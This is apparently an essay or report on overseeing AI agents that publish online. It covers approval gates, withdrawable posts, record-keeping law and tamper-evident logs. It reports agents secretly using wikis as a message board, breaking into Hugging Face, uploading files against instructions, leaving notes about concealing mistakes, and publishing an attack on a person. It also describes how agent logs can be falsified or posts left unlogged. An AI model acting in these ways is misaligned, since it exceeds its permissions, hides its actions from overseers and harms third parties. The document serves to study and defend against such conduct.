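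*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's and a physician's checks of 100 AI-drafted replies to patients. The model used up to five similar past exchanges as a guide. It assigned 59 of the physician's 102 specific error labels, plus 75 that the physician hadn't assigned. Newer models would probably do better, but an approver who found more than half the warnings mistaken would soon start ignoring them.

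How thoroughly the second model checks drafts also depends on what it is told about them. According to the prompt in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty (27 ÷ 600 minutes). When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% but the actual rate was 30%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft.

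That was a sensible response to false information. With a 3% error rate, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes per draft, which is less time than the check takes. At 30%, it loses three hours. An operator shouldn't tell the second model that the agent is usually right without measuring how often it is. They should also include the bakery's losses in the harm from an error, or the model will check too little.

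The second model should raise specific doubts and leave the decision to the person. A note such as "The inspection record gives a different street number" shows the approver what to check, whereas a score of 96% does not and may discourage them from checking at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate because they anchored on the number.

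**The program should limit how many drafts it sends for approval.** If a proper check takes five minutes and the operator has half an hour a day, the program should accept at most six flagged drafts a day. Under that limit, the AI Village agents could have sent at most 84 emails in those two weeks. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else look into long runs of approvals. An operator could also include an occasional draft with a known error, which the program would refuse to publish even if the approver missed the error.

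### What current products ask about

Most agent products ask for permission to act, but this often differs from asking someone to read what the agent will publish. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared several of these products in May of that year and found that most approval prompts in use showed a raw command on a single line. The table adds WordPress.com and npm, whose drafts and staged releases come closer to a proper review before publication.

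| Product | What a person approves | Problem for public posts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to other services | An action, with little or no context | The approver may not see the text |
| Manus, a general-purpose agent, on its default setting | An action, with little or no context | The approver may not see the text |
| Devin, a programming agent | A plan | The text may not exist yet |
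| Claude Code | Actions, unless the user has set rules or turned approval off | A command may not show what it publishes |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Depends on the approval mode and fixed rules | A command may not show what it publishes |
| WordPress.com | Each change, with new posts saved as drafts | Edits to published posts go live at once |
| npm staged publishing | A finished package | The maintainer may approve it without reading the README |

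*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* also found that no product adjusted its questions to the risk of each action. That may be changing. In August, Yan described an automatic mode in Claude Code alongside its fixed "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, which can apply to particular commands, folders or websites. Yan also cited a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority.

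For an agent that publishes through GitHub, as Rathbun did, a "deny" rule for the blog's repository, combined with a separate publishing program like the one for the news blog, would work better than setting "git push" to "ask". With "ask", the operator would see the command many times a day, usually for ordinary code, and would have to open the files to find out whether one contained a blog post.

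## The case for withdrawable posts and the case for lasting records

Reviewers will miss some false posts, however good the approval gate is. An operator who can withdraw a post can limit its damage, but can also hide what an agent did. The case for withdrawal and the case for lasting records both draw on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents filled public wikis with messages to one another.

### The messages on DseWiki

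DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. In May 2026, AI agents began using it as a message board to share answers and tips for the timed questions they were working on, which required looking up facts on the web. OpenAI had not meant the agents to post anything. When a moderator deleted their pages, the agents kept copies.

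Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) reported about 18,000 posts by these agents, most of them on DseWiki, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents first wrote on DseWiki on May 24, became much more active on June 16, and stopped on June 22, apart from edits on two days in early July. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, but could not recover a few because the sites don't save very short edits. They published the data on September 4, after leaving out ordinary users' edits and trying to remove all personal information.

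Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, a day before the agents stopped. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that the company had found the message board and stepped in. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own but did not say when it had learned of the posts. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

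In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed that incident quickly, but its final report in August did not mention the wiki. In a September 5 statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had already reported "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" in three publications and had considered the wiki incident similar. The company promised a framework for deciding when to disclose such incidents.

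OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. In one incident, agents uploaded files to public websites despite instructions to use only local files (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose an incident.

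Other people had meanwhile used the published data to search for more sites. Satter and Seetharaman's Reuters report of September 9, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. One had counted 18 new sites and another 23, and all the investigators Reuters spoke to agreed there were more than ten. These counts are less certain than the original finding because nobody had traced most of the new sites' posts to a particular company, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* noted. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that in October, Wikipedia's host published a list of edits by OpenAI agents that it had found in its own investigation.

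### The argument for withdrawal

1. Agents publish harmful errors, and their operators cannot catch them all.
2. A harmful post does more damage as more people read and copy it.
3. An operator who prepares before posting can limit the reading and copying cheaply.
4. Whoever creates a risk should limit it.

Therefore, operators should publish agents' posts in a form that they can withdraw.

There is good evidence that operators miss errors. In the approval experiments, reviewers allowed many bad requests. Developers' tests also have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways existing tests had not covered. The company paused access to the model, although only its own staff had been using it.

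Critics can reply that an operator who can't catch an agent's errors shouldn't let it publish. They are right about some agents, such as MJ Rathbun, which could have sent its operator private reports instead. But newspaper editors also miss their writers' mistakes, and we don't conclude that newspapers should close. A ban can also fail. OpenAI's agents posted thousands of times even though OpenAI had not allowed them to post.

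An agent's harmful post usually does more damage as more people read it. A false story about a bakery, for example, drives away more customers as more of them hear it. A published password is one exception, because a single thief who copies it can do most of the harm.

The more serious worry is that withdrawing a post may attract readers to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer to have an aerial picture of her house removed from a website about the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her lawyers. More than 420,000 people visited the site in the following month.

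Cases like this are famous because the removal backfired, and few people hear about removals that worked. Streisand was also trying to make someone else remove an accurate photo, which gave people a reason to take sides. An operator who withdraws their own agent's false post and explains why is less likely to provoke a dispute.

A rough calculation can help an operator decide. Suppose the bakery post would get 1,000 more readers if it stayed up and none if it were withdrawn, unless the withdrawal set off a controversy, which would bring 20,000. Withdrawing the post then reduces expected readership if the chance of a controversy is below 1,000 ÷ 20,000, or 5%. Even above 5%, withdrawal may be better for the bakery, because readers drawn by the controversy learn that the story was false.

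An agent's operator can easily limit reading and copying on a blog it controls by holding a post for a few hours or announcing it with a neutral link. But in the wiki incident, OpenAI couldn't have prepared a withdrawal routine for a forgotten wiki where it didn't expect its agents to write. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Satter and Seetharaman. The argument therefore supports withdrawable posts only on channels that the agent's operator has chosen. Elsewhere, the agent's operator has to prevent posts or help the people who find them.

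Easy withdrawal may also make operators careless, because someone who expects to be able to delete an agent's mistakes has less reason to read its drafts. If withdrawal prevents 40% of the harm from an average error, operators would have to let through about 1.67 times as many errors (1 ÷ 0.6) to cancel the benefit. That increase of two thirds seems large, but it could happen if an operator stopped reading drafts altogether.

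The operator can reduce this temptation by making withdrawals visible. If a blog lists every post it has withdrawn, with the reason, readers can judge how careful the operator is. An operator who withdrew thirty posts in a month would need to explain why there were so many.

The principle that whoever creates a risk should limit it is plausible, and the people who had to deal with the wiki posts appealed to something like it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, told Reuters that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind" the agents. But an operator who can change a post to protect others can also change it to protect themselves. Suppose the blog reports on Monday that the bakery failed its inspection, the bakery's owner complains to her customers about the story, and on Friday the same page reports that the bakery passed. The original story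 no longer seems to exist, so her customers may think she invented it.

Operators can limit the risk without this kind of silent rewriting. A notice saying that the operator has withdrawn the Monday story stops new readers from believing it just as well as a rewritten page would, and it also supports the owner's account. An operator's right to withdraw a post therefore doesn't include a right to pretend it never existed. If the post revealed where someone was hiding from a violent relative, however, a detailed notice could help the relative work out what it had said, so the notice should give as little detail as possible.

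### The argument for lasting records

1. People outside the company that built or ran an agent need evidence of what it did.
2. Developers do not always disclose this.
3. People who control deletion have an interest in using it.

Therefore, some record of an agent's publications should survive that its developer and operator cannot erase.

Outsiders can use evidence like the wiki posts to look for related activity elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent, which searched other sites for the same odd names and phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios. Site owners can run the same searches to check whether they have been affected. Without the deleted pages, there would have been fewer phrases to search for.

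Von Arx went further and wrote that she doubted the Hugging Face break-in would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. This is harder to accept, because OpenAI apparently knew about the posts more than two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it. Public knowledge would have helped only if outsiders had pressed the company to change its tests in that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, makes the more modest claim that the posts help explain what happened later, partly by showing that agents will behave this way on a harmless task.

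A record that helps researchers can be a burden on the people it names. If nobody could erase the attack on Shambaugh, employers could find it for the rest of his life. A record can also expose third parties' information. Traces of OpenAI's agents on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University included someone's access key, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

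Researchers can often remove personal details and lose very little. The wiki posts were interesting for how many there were and what the agents were trying to do, and ordinary people's names had almost nothing to do with either. Redaction works less well for an attack on one person. A copy of Rathbun's post without Shambaugh's name would still show that an agent had written something vicious, but Shambaugh would need the original to prove in court that it was about him. The reply to the objection is therefore that a record can last without being public, and that access should depend on who needs it as evidence.

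People disagree about whether developers disclose enough. OpenAI can point out that it announced the Hugging Face break-in quickly, described related behavior in earlier publications, and sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. No company can report every odd thing its agents do, so it has to choose what to disclose. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* supports part of this defense. The break-in had security consequences for another company, while the wiki posts looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

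But outsiders could not judge whether the wiki posts were "similar" to earlier cases until they saw the posts. According to Nolan, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer. No American law required OpenAI to make the wiki incident public. Mowshowitz concludes that disclosure has to be mandatory. Lasting records are useful even if OpenAI made an honest mistake about what was worth reporting, because the public would be just as uninformed.

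The public posts are still only a partial substitute for disclosure. Von Arx and colleagues had no access to the agents' written reasoning, which stayed inside OpenAI and would probably have shown much more about what the agents were trying to do. A rule that protects only published text would leave that reasoning under the developer's control.

The wiki incident is a weak example of the interest in deletion. A moderator deleted the pages because they were unwanted, and there is no sign that OpenAI deleted any of them. Operators can also have reasons to keep records. If Rathbun's operator did not order the attack on Shambaugh, a log of the operator's messages to the agent would have been the best proof.

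These points weaken the claim that people delete records to hide something, but deleting a record for an innocent reason destroys the evidence just as thoroughly. The deleted wiki pages survived because the software kept a history, though nobody had planned for researchers to need it. A company that destroyed its logs would face awkward questions, but an anonymous operator can wipe a machine and disappear. Rathbun's operator wiped the machine and still hasn't given a name.

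The case for withdrawable posts and the case for lasting records are compatible more often than they may seem, because the first is about what the public sees at a web address and the second is about whether evidence of the post exists anywhere. Designs that remove a post from view but keep proof of it can serve both. But someone must have the authority to use them, and the law already settles some of the questions about who does.

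### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the data has been used unlawfully or when they have successfully objected to its use. The controller, the organization that decides how and why to use the data, must normally respond within a month but can take up to two more months for complicated requests.

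An agent's operator will often be the controller. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, but a hobbyist with a public blog can't rely on that exemption. The EU's highest court ruled in 2003 that an earlier version of it did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who posted information about her colleagues on a website. The GDPR protects only living people. If the bakery is a company, it has no right to erasure, but its owner does if the post is about her.

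Article 17 also requires a controller that has made the data public and has to erase it to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it that the person wants links and copies erased. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. Article 19 adds a duty to report the erasure to each recipient to whom the controller disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A list of email recipients and forum threads would make both duties much easier to meet.

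The right has exceptions that protect records. A controller may keep data to the extent necessary for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation to keep it
- certain public-health purposes
- archiving in the public interest, or research, if erasure would seriously damage the work
- making or defending legal claims.

Because of the words "to the extent necessary", a lawsuit may justify keeping the bakery post in a locked folder for two years, but not leaving it on the blog's front page. EU law had already distinguished between a text and the ways of finding it in a 2014 case, in which a Spanish lawyer complained that a Google search for his name led to old newspaper notices about his debts. The court held that people could have such links removed from searches for their names even if the newspaper was entitled to keep the page online. The ruling only partly helped him,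 because the case made his debts widely known.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically in logs. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the duties start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as toys and lifts, they start on August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

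An agent that writes neighborhood news is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its operator would have no duty to keep logs even in 2028. An agent intended to influence votes might be high-risk. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If it had applied to the wiki agents, the logs from their busiest week, June 16 to 22, could have been gone by late December. That would have been late enough for the September report, but possibly too early for someone who began investigating the following January.

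Another part of the Act, Article 55, already requires developers of the most powerful models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either description, and that the reports go to authorities, not the public.

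The Commission said in September that it was investigating the wiki incident and had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when the report had arrived (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a different incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about how far the Act reaches when agents have hacked other companies.

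In the United States, people and companies must keep relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when someone fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records and the lost records can't be replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. If the person meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can let the jury assume it was unfavorable to that person, or even decide the case against them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

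Authorities can remove any doubt about the duty by writing to a company. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They told the company to keep every record of the incident, including any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The letter concerned the break-in, and it may or may not have covered the wiki posts, depending on its wording. OpenAI had not yet told the public about those posts when the letter was sent.

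If the bakery's owner emails the blog's operator on Wednesday and mentions a lawyer, the operator can still take the post down, and probably should. But they should first save the post, the agent's drafts and logs, and their own messages to the agent. If they delete everything, they may lose the only proof that the mistake was innocent, and a court may hold the deletion against them.

These laws conflict less than one might expect, because the right to erasure doesn't apply where another law requires a record or someone needs it for a legal claim. But they leave a large gap, since there may be no duty to keep any record left by a blogging agent that isn't high-risk and whose operator doesn't expect a lawsuit.

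### Who may withdraw a text

Most people who accept one of the two arguments can accept much of the other. They are likely to disagree about who gets to decide whether a post is withdrawn. The same feature lets a considerate operator remove a false accusation and lets a company remove evidence, so how easy people want withdrawal to be will depend on which case they have in mind.

| Who withdraws | Reason to allow it | How it can go wrong |
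|---|---|---|
| Agent | It can act within seconds, at any hour | It may hide its own mistakes, or obey a stranger who asks it to remove a true post |
| Operator | They gave the agent its accounts and answer for what it posts | They may want to hide evidence, or may be asleep, anonymous or unwilling |
| Platform | The text is on its site and its moderators do the cleaning up | It may remove a true post to avoid trouble, or destroy evidence without meaning to |
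| Person harmed | They suffer the damage and may be the first to know the post is false | They may want to suppress a true post |

The agent has the weakest claim to permanent deletion. One of the six reports that OpenAI published in September concerned a model that, during training, had left notes for later sessions about concealing mistakes. One of the notes, quoted by Forlini, read "Be transparent only if asked." A model with that habit could use permanent deletion to remove the evidence before its operator saw it. But an agent that discovers it has published a home address while its operator is asleep should be able to hide the post immediately, as long as it can't erase the stored original or the record of what it did.

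**The operator** is normally the only one of the four who can retract a post, since the others can only hide it. That ability doesn't justify giving the operator control over every copy. A company can withdraw a press release but has no right to collect it from newspapers' files, and there seems to be no reason to give an agent's operator more control than that.

A platform has a strong claim to remove what it never agreed to host. Wikipedia allows bots only if their operators disclose them and its volunteer editors approve, and OpenAI's agents had no such approval. Some operators still object. The person behind TomWikiAssist called its ban an "overreaction" and complained about attempts to find out who was running the agent, according to Gizmodo. Removing an agent from a site inconveniences its operator but doesn't stop the operator from publishing elsewhere, as the agent's blog posts about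 the ban showed.

Expecting a volunteer moderator to preserve evidence for the company whose agents made the mess would be unfair. The company should contact the site, offer to pay for the cleanup, and save a copy of the pages before anyone deletes them. On September 9, more than eleven weeks after addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki, Leitner said the company had not contacted him.

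**The person harmed** has the most to lose, but letting them decide would allow a bakery that really had failed its inspection to remove the news from the blog. It would also have produced an unexpected result in Shambaugh's case, since he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account. The GDPR gives people a right to ask for erasure, with exceptions that somebody else has to apply.

Under American copyright law, a website that wants legal protection generally removes material on the basis of a valid complaint alone. If the person who posted it objects, the website puts it back after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. This process removes material quickly, but people have used it to hide criticism for a couple of weeks at a time. A complaint about an agent's post could justify a much shorter pause, because the operator can often check it immediately. For example, comparing the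 bakery's street number with the inspection record takes a minute. If the operator doesn't answer within a day, the platform could keep the post hidden until they do, which would at least give anonymous operators a reason to watch for complaints.

People harmed by the same post may also disagree about whether to destroy it. Suppose the false story about the bakery named the employee who supposedly caused the failure, and the owner fired her because of it. The owner now wants every copy destroyed. The employee also wants the post out of sight, but she needs it to show why she lost her job. The operator can take the post down but should keep the original until the employee's claim is over.

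## Withdrawing a text while keeping proof of it

An operator can largely satisfy both the bakery's owner and the employee she fired by keeping the public copy separate from the evidence record. The public copy is the post on the blog, which the operator can replace with a tombstone at any time. The evidence record is a stored account of what the agent published, when, and on whose authority, and neither the agent nor the operator can alter or delete it.

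Someone other than the operator has to hold the record of a withdrawn text, because the operator can wipe their own machine, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The record could be held by a law firm, a library or a company that already stores documents for other people.

### What the record holds

The custodian should rely on the operator's word as little as possible, so the table also lists who else could confirm each item.

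| Item | For the bakery post | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The whole post, with its headline and pictures | The custodian, by loading the public page |
| Time | Monday, 9:00 a.m. | Whoever runs the log that timestamps the record |
| Account | The blog's publishing account | The blog's host |
| Model | Its name and version | The company that runs the model |
| Instructions | "Report this month's hygiene inspections," plus any standing instructions and later messages | The company that runs the model, if it keeps customers' requests |
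| Approver | The operator, and what the approval gate showed them | A separate approval service |

The program that runs an agent usually writes the only record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that program. Records can have gaps even when nobody is cheating. In 19 of 28 runs, the record kept by SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left out tool calls the model had made, because SWE-agent had rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections.

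Careful readers often miss alterations to a record. When researchers changed one passage in each of 115 records, human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Comparing the program's record with a second one worked far better. The researchers logged the traffic between the program and the model from outside the program, then checked the program's record against that log for anything left out or made up. In one test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the outside log exactly, which suggests that a provider could confirm which model was used and what instructions it received.

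The approver's entry also needs a second source. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The mail server recorded the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that recipient and document. Under the firm's policy, only a permission from that server counts as approval, so this one email disproves the claim. On the news blog, the approval service should report each approval directly to the custodian, so that the agent can't record one that nobody gave.

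### Committing to a text without showing it

A hash commitment lets the operator fix today what a text says and reveal the text later, or never. The blog's publishing tool would make one like this:

1. It generates a salt, a string of 32 random bytes, and keeps it secret.

2. It joins the salt *r* to the text *m* and runs the result through a hash function *H*, such as SHA-256. The commitment is *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means joining the two end to end.

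3. It sends *c* to an append-only log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones. An independent organization runs the log and returns a signed receipt with a number and the time.

4. It sends the salt and the text to the custodian, who computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the log. Without this check, the operator could lodge a blank page.

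5. It publishes the post with the receipt number on it. The custodian loads the page and compares it with the lodged text, because the tool might have lodged a harmless post and published a different one.

6. If the operator withdraws the post, the tombstone shows the receipt number, the hash and the reason.

7. An auditor who has permission gets the salt and the text from the custodian, computes the hash, and compares it with the tombstone and the log. If they match, this is the text that the operator committed to on Monday.

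The tool can make a separate commitment, with its own salt, for each of the other items. The custodian could then show the employee the text without showing her the operator's instructions.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the operator can't later pass off a milder version of the story as the original, and an accuser can't pass off a nastier one.

The salt stops people from recovering a short text by guessing. Suppose the agent publishes "The bakery's alarm code is 4827", and the tombstone shows an unsalted hash of that sentence. Anyone who guesses the wording can hash all 10,000 possible codes and find the match in well under a second. With a salt, they would also have to guess 32 random bytes, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

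The salt also prevents people who saved the post from using the tombstone to prove that their copy is genuine, unless the custodian gives them the salt. This is useful when the post made a false accusation.

If every copy of the salt is lost, the custodian can't use the hash to show that a text is the one the operator committed to, even if the custodian still has that text. A second custodian should therefore keep a copy of the salt for as long as anyone may need the evidence.

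After that, destroying the salt is useful because the hash has to stay in the log. In the IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of messaging apps' encryption keys, the service responds to an erasure request by deleting the data and the secret value that serves as the salt. Nobody can then recover the data from what remains. The IETF's draft protocol for these logs recommends that a service be able to delete each such value separately.

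### How a log reveals tampering

Outsiders need a way to check that nobody has rewritten the log. Certificate Transparency, which already protects much of the web, provides one.

A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. If an authority gives a thief a certificate for a bank's website, the thief can easily impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. The bank can watch these logs for certificates it never requested. The logs make a bad certificate hard to hide, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

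Each log is a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. The organization running the log signs the root and publishes it. A log with seven entries looks like this:

| Hash | What it combines |
|---|---|
| A | Entries 1 and 2 |
| B | Entries 3 and 4 |
| C | Entries 5 and 6 |
| D | A and B |
| E | C and entry 7 |
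| Root | D and E |

Suppose the bakery post is entry 4. To prove it is in the log, the log's server supplies A, E and the hash of entry 3. The auditor combines the hashes of entries 3 and 4 to get B, then A and B to get D, then D and E to get the root. If this root matches the signed one, the post is in the log.

An auditor can also check that the log has only grown. When it had four entries, its root was D. An auditor who saved D needs only E to calculate the new root. If someone has since changed entry 2, the log's A and D have changed too, and the root calculated from the saved D won't match the published root.

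The proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same method to agents' actions, reports a proof size of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

Whoever runs the log could still keep two versions, showing one to the employee's lawyer and the other to everyone else, and each would pass these checks. People can expose the fraud by comparing the signed roots they have received, but Laurie and colleagues don't specify how, and they treat each log as a trusted third party. Independent witnesses who sign each root would help. An operator who runs their own log gains much less, because outsiders still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

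Certificates are public, so the bank can search the logs for its own name. The bakery's owner can't do the same with a log of salted hashes, because the entries don't show whom a post is about.

### Posts that never reach the log

A log can prove what someone entered in it, but not that they entered everything. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories that leave the same log. In one, the agent publishes two approved posts and logs both. In the other, it also publishes a third post that nobody approved, and doesn't log it. Nobody can tell from the log alone which history took place. Signatures and outside copies of the root don't help, because they cover only the entries that the agent submitted.

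Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a hash chain, a simpler kind of log in which each entry includes the previous entry's hash. They made an agent program falsify its own record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half and inventing a sentence in the rest. The hash chain passed verification every time.

Requiring a numbered receipt before each post makes it harder to hide a post. The program that holds the blog's passwords would not publish until it had the agent's next number from the log. If the custodian had records for posts 1 to 22 and 24 to 40, the operator would have to explain what happened to number 23. The program should also record failed attempts to publish, so that they don't look like hidden posts.

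An auditor can use post numbers to detect a gap in the middle of a series but not at the end. If someone hides the last five of 40 posts, the auditor sees an unbroken series up to 35. The organization running the log should therefore publish a signed statement of each agent's latest post number every day.

An operator who knows the blog's password can still post by hand without a receipt, unless the website refuses such posts. Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate from a public authority if the certificate lacks proof of logging, which gives authorities a strong reason to log their certificates. A forum could similarly require a valid receipt for every post from an agent's account.

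The website could also write the receipt itself. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which each service an agent contacts signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and adds it to a public log. The agent and its operator can't forge the receipt because they don't have the service's key. On a blog, the owner and the operator are often the same person, so the receipts should go to the custodian instead. Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to take part and that none had yet adopted Sello.

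Even if many sites issued receipts, an agent could still post on one that didn't. OpenAI's agents used a wiki that nobody would have thought to include. Unless the operator limits the agent to listed sites, evidence of such posts depends on the site's own history or on an archive.

### Trust, privacy law and cost

A custodian can leak the record, lose it, go out of business or side with the operator. Giving a second custodian a full copy protects against loss but adds another place from which the record could leak. The tool could instead encrypt the record and split the key among three custodians, so that any two could open it but none could alone. Vanish split its keys in the same way. However, two custodians would have to cooperate to check each new post. In any arrangement, the contract should let people harmed by a post ask for access without the operator's consent.

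Even a salted hash of personal data counts as personal data under the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final text in July 2026. An unsalted hash generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain, a database that many computers copy and that is very hard to edit. Once the salt is gone, nobody should be able to connect a salted hash to the original text, provided the salt hasn't leaked and the hash function is still secure.

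The guidelines apply only partly to a chain that a single organization runs for itself, and an append-only log need not be a blockchain. Their advice is still useful because the log has the same difficulty with deletion. The EDPB says organizations should plan for erasure from the start and consider other tools if they don't need such strong protection against changes. The operator should therefore keep names out of the log's visible fields and make sure the custodians can destroy every copy of a salt, and it probably doesn't need to log a post like a street-fair notice.

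Some logs let old entries expire instead. McMillion (2026) explains in slides for a standards meeting that the maximum lifetime of these entries can't exceed the legal deadline for deleting data. The GDPR normally allows a month, and the employee may need her evidence much later. Destroying a salt once nobody needs the evidence anymore is therefore a better way to keep proof.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. A Certificate Transparency log can't change its hash function once it is running, so its operators have to freeze it and start another. Custodians who keep records for decades should enter them in a log with a newer hash function before the old one fails.

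The system needs little computing power or storage. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and half a kilobyte of data for each Sello receipt, not counting the time needed to submit it to a public log. Ten 50-kilobyte posts a day would take up about 180 megabytes a year. Paying the custodian's staff to decide who may see a record would cost more. A hobbyist could send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time, and leave the salt and text with a lawyer. This proves that a text existed by a certain date, but without numbered receipts, the operator can leave out any post.

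### An attack, a faulty proof and a leaked key

If Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh had been published under this design and the operator had withdrawn it the next day, the tombstone would have shown that the operator no longer stood behind the post and that it contained false claims, without repeating them. Shambaugh could have gotten the full text from the custodian. A court could have ordered the custodian to release the SOUL.md file in use that day, the operator's messages and the approval record. With those records, Shambaugh might not have had to estimate the chance that the operator directed the attack.

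This operator had switched between several companies' models, so confirming all the messages would have needed help from all of those companies. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous probably wouldn't have joined such a scheme voluntarily, so GitHub would have had to require it.

Some faulty manuscripts don't need to be hidden, such as the three mathematics manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October 2026. In such cases, the publisher can leave the text up under a withdrawal banner and publish the salt. Anyone can then check that the manuscript is the one originally posted, with no quiet repairs to the proof. A repaired version gets its own receipt, and people who cited the first version can still show what it said.

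If an agent publishes server setup instructions that include a working access key, the operator can cancel the key and withdraw the post. The custodian still holds a copy of the key, but it no longer works. If the post had instead included someone's home address, the custodian's copy would remain a danger.

The tool can prepare for this by hashing each paragraph with its own salt, then hashing the list of those hashes and entering the final hash in the log. The custodian can later destroy the paragraph that contains the address, along with that paragraph's salt, but keep its hash. An auditor can still verify every other paragraph and see where the missing one was, but can't work out its text.

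After the withdrawals, each party can see the following:

| Party | Attack post | Faulty manuscript | Leaked key |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reader | Tombstone with the reason and the hash | Full text, banner and salt | Tombstone saying that the post exposed a key |
| Person affected | Full text on request, and the instructions if a court allows it | Everything a new reader sees | The post on request, without any paragraph the custodian has destroyed |
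| Operator | Their own copies, and the tombstone | Everything a new reader sees | Their own copies, unless they have deleted them |
| Agent | A note not to repeat the accusation | The reason for the withdrawal | A note that the key is canceled, without the key |
| Custodian | The whole record | The whole record | The record, without any destroyed paragraph |
| Authorized auditor | The parts the custodian may release, with proof that they match the log | The text, and other parts the custodian may release | The remaining paragraphs, with proof that they match the log |
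| Person watching the log | A number, a time and hashes | The same, and the published text to check against them | A number, a time and hashes |
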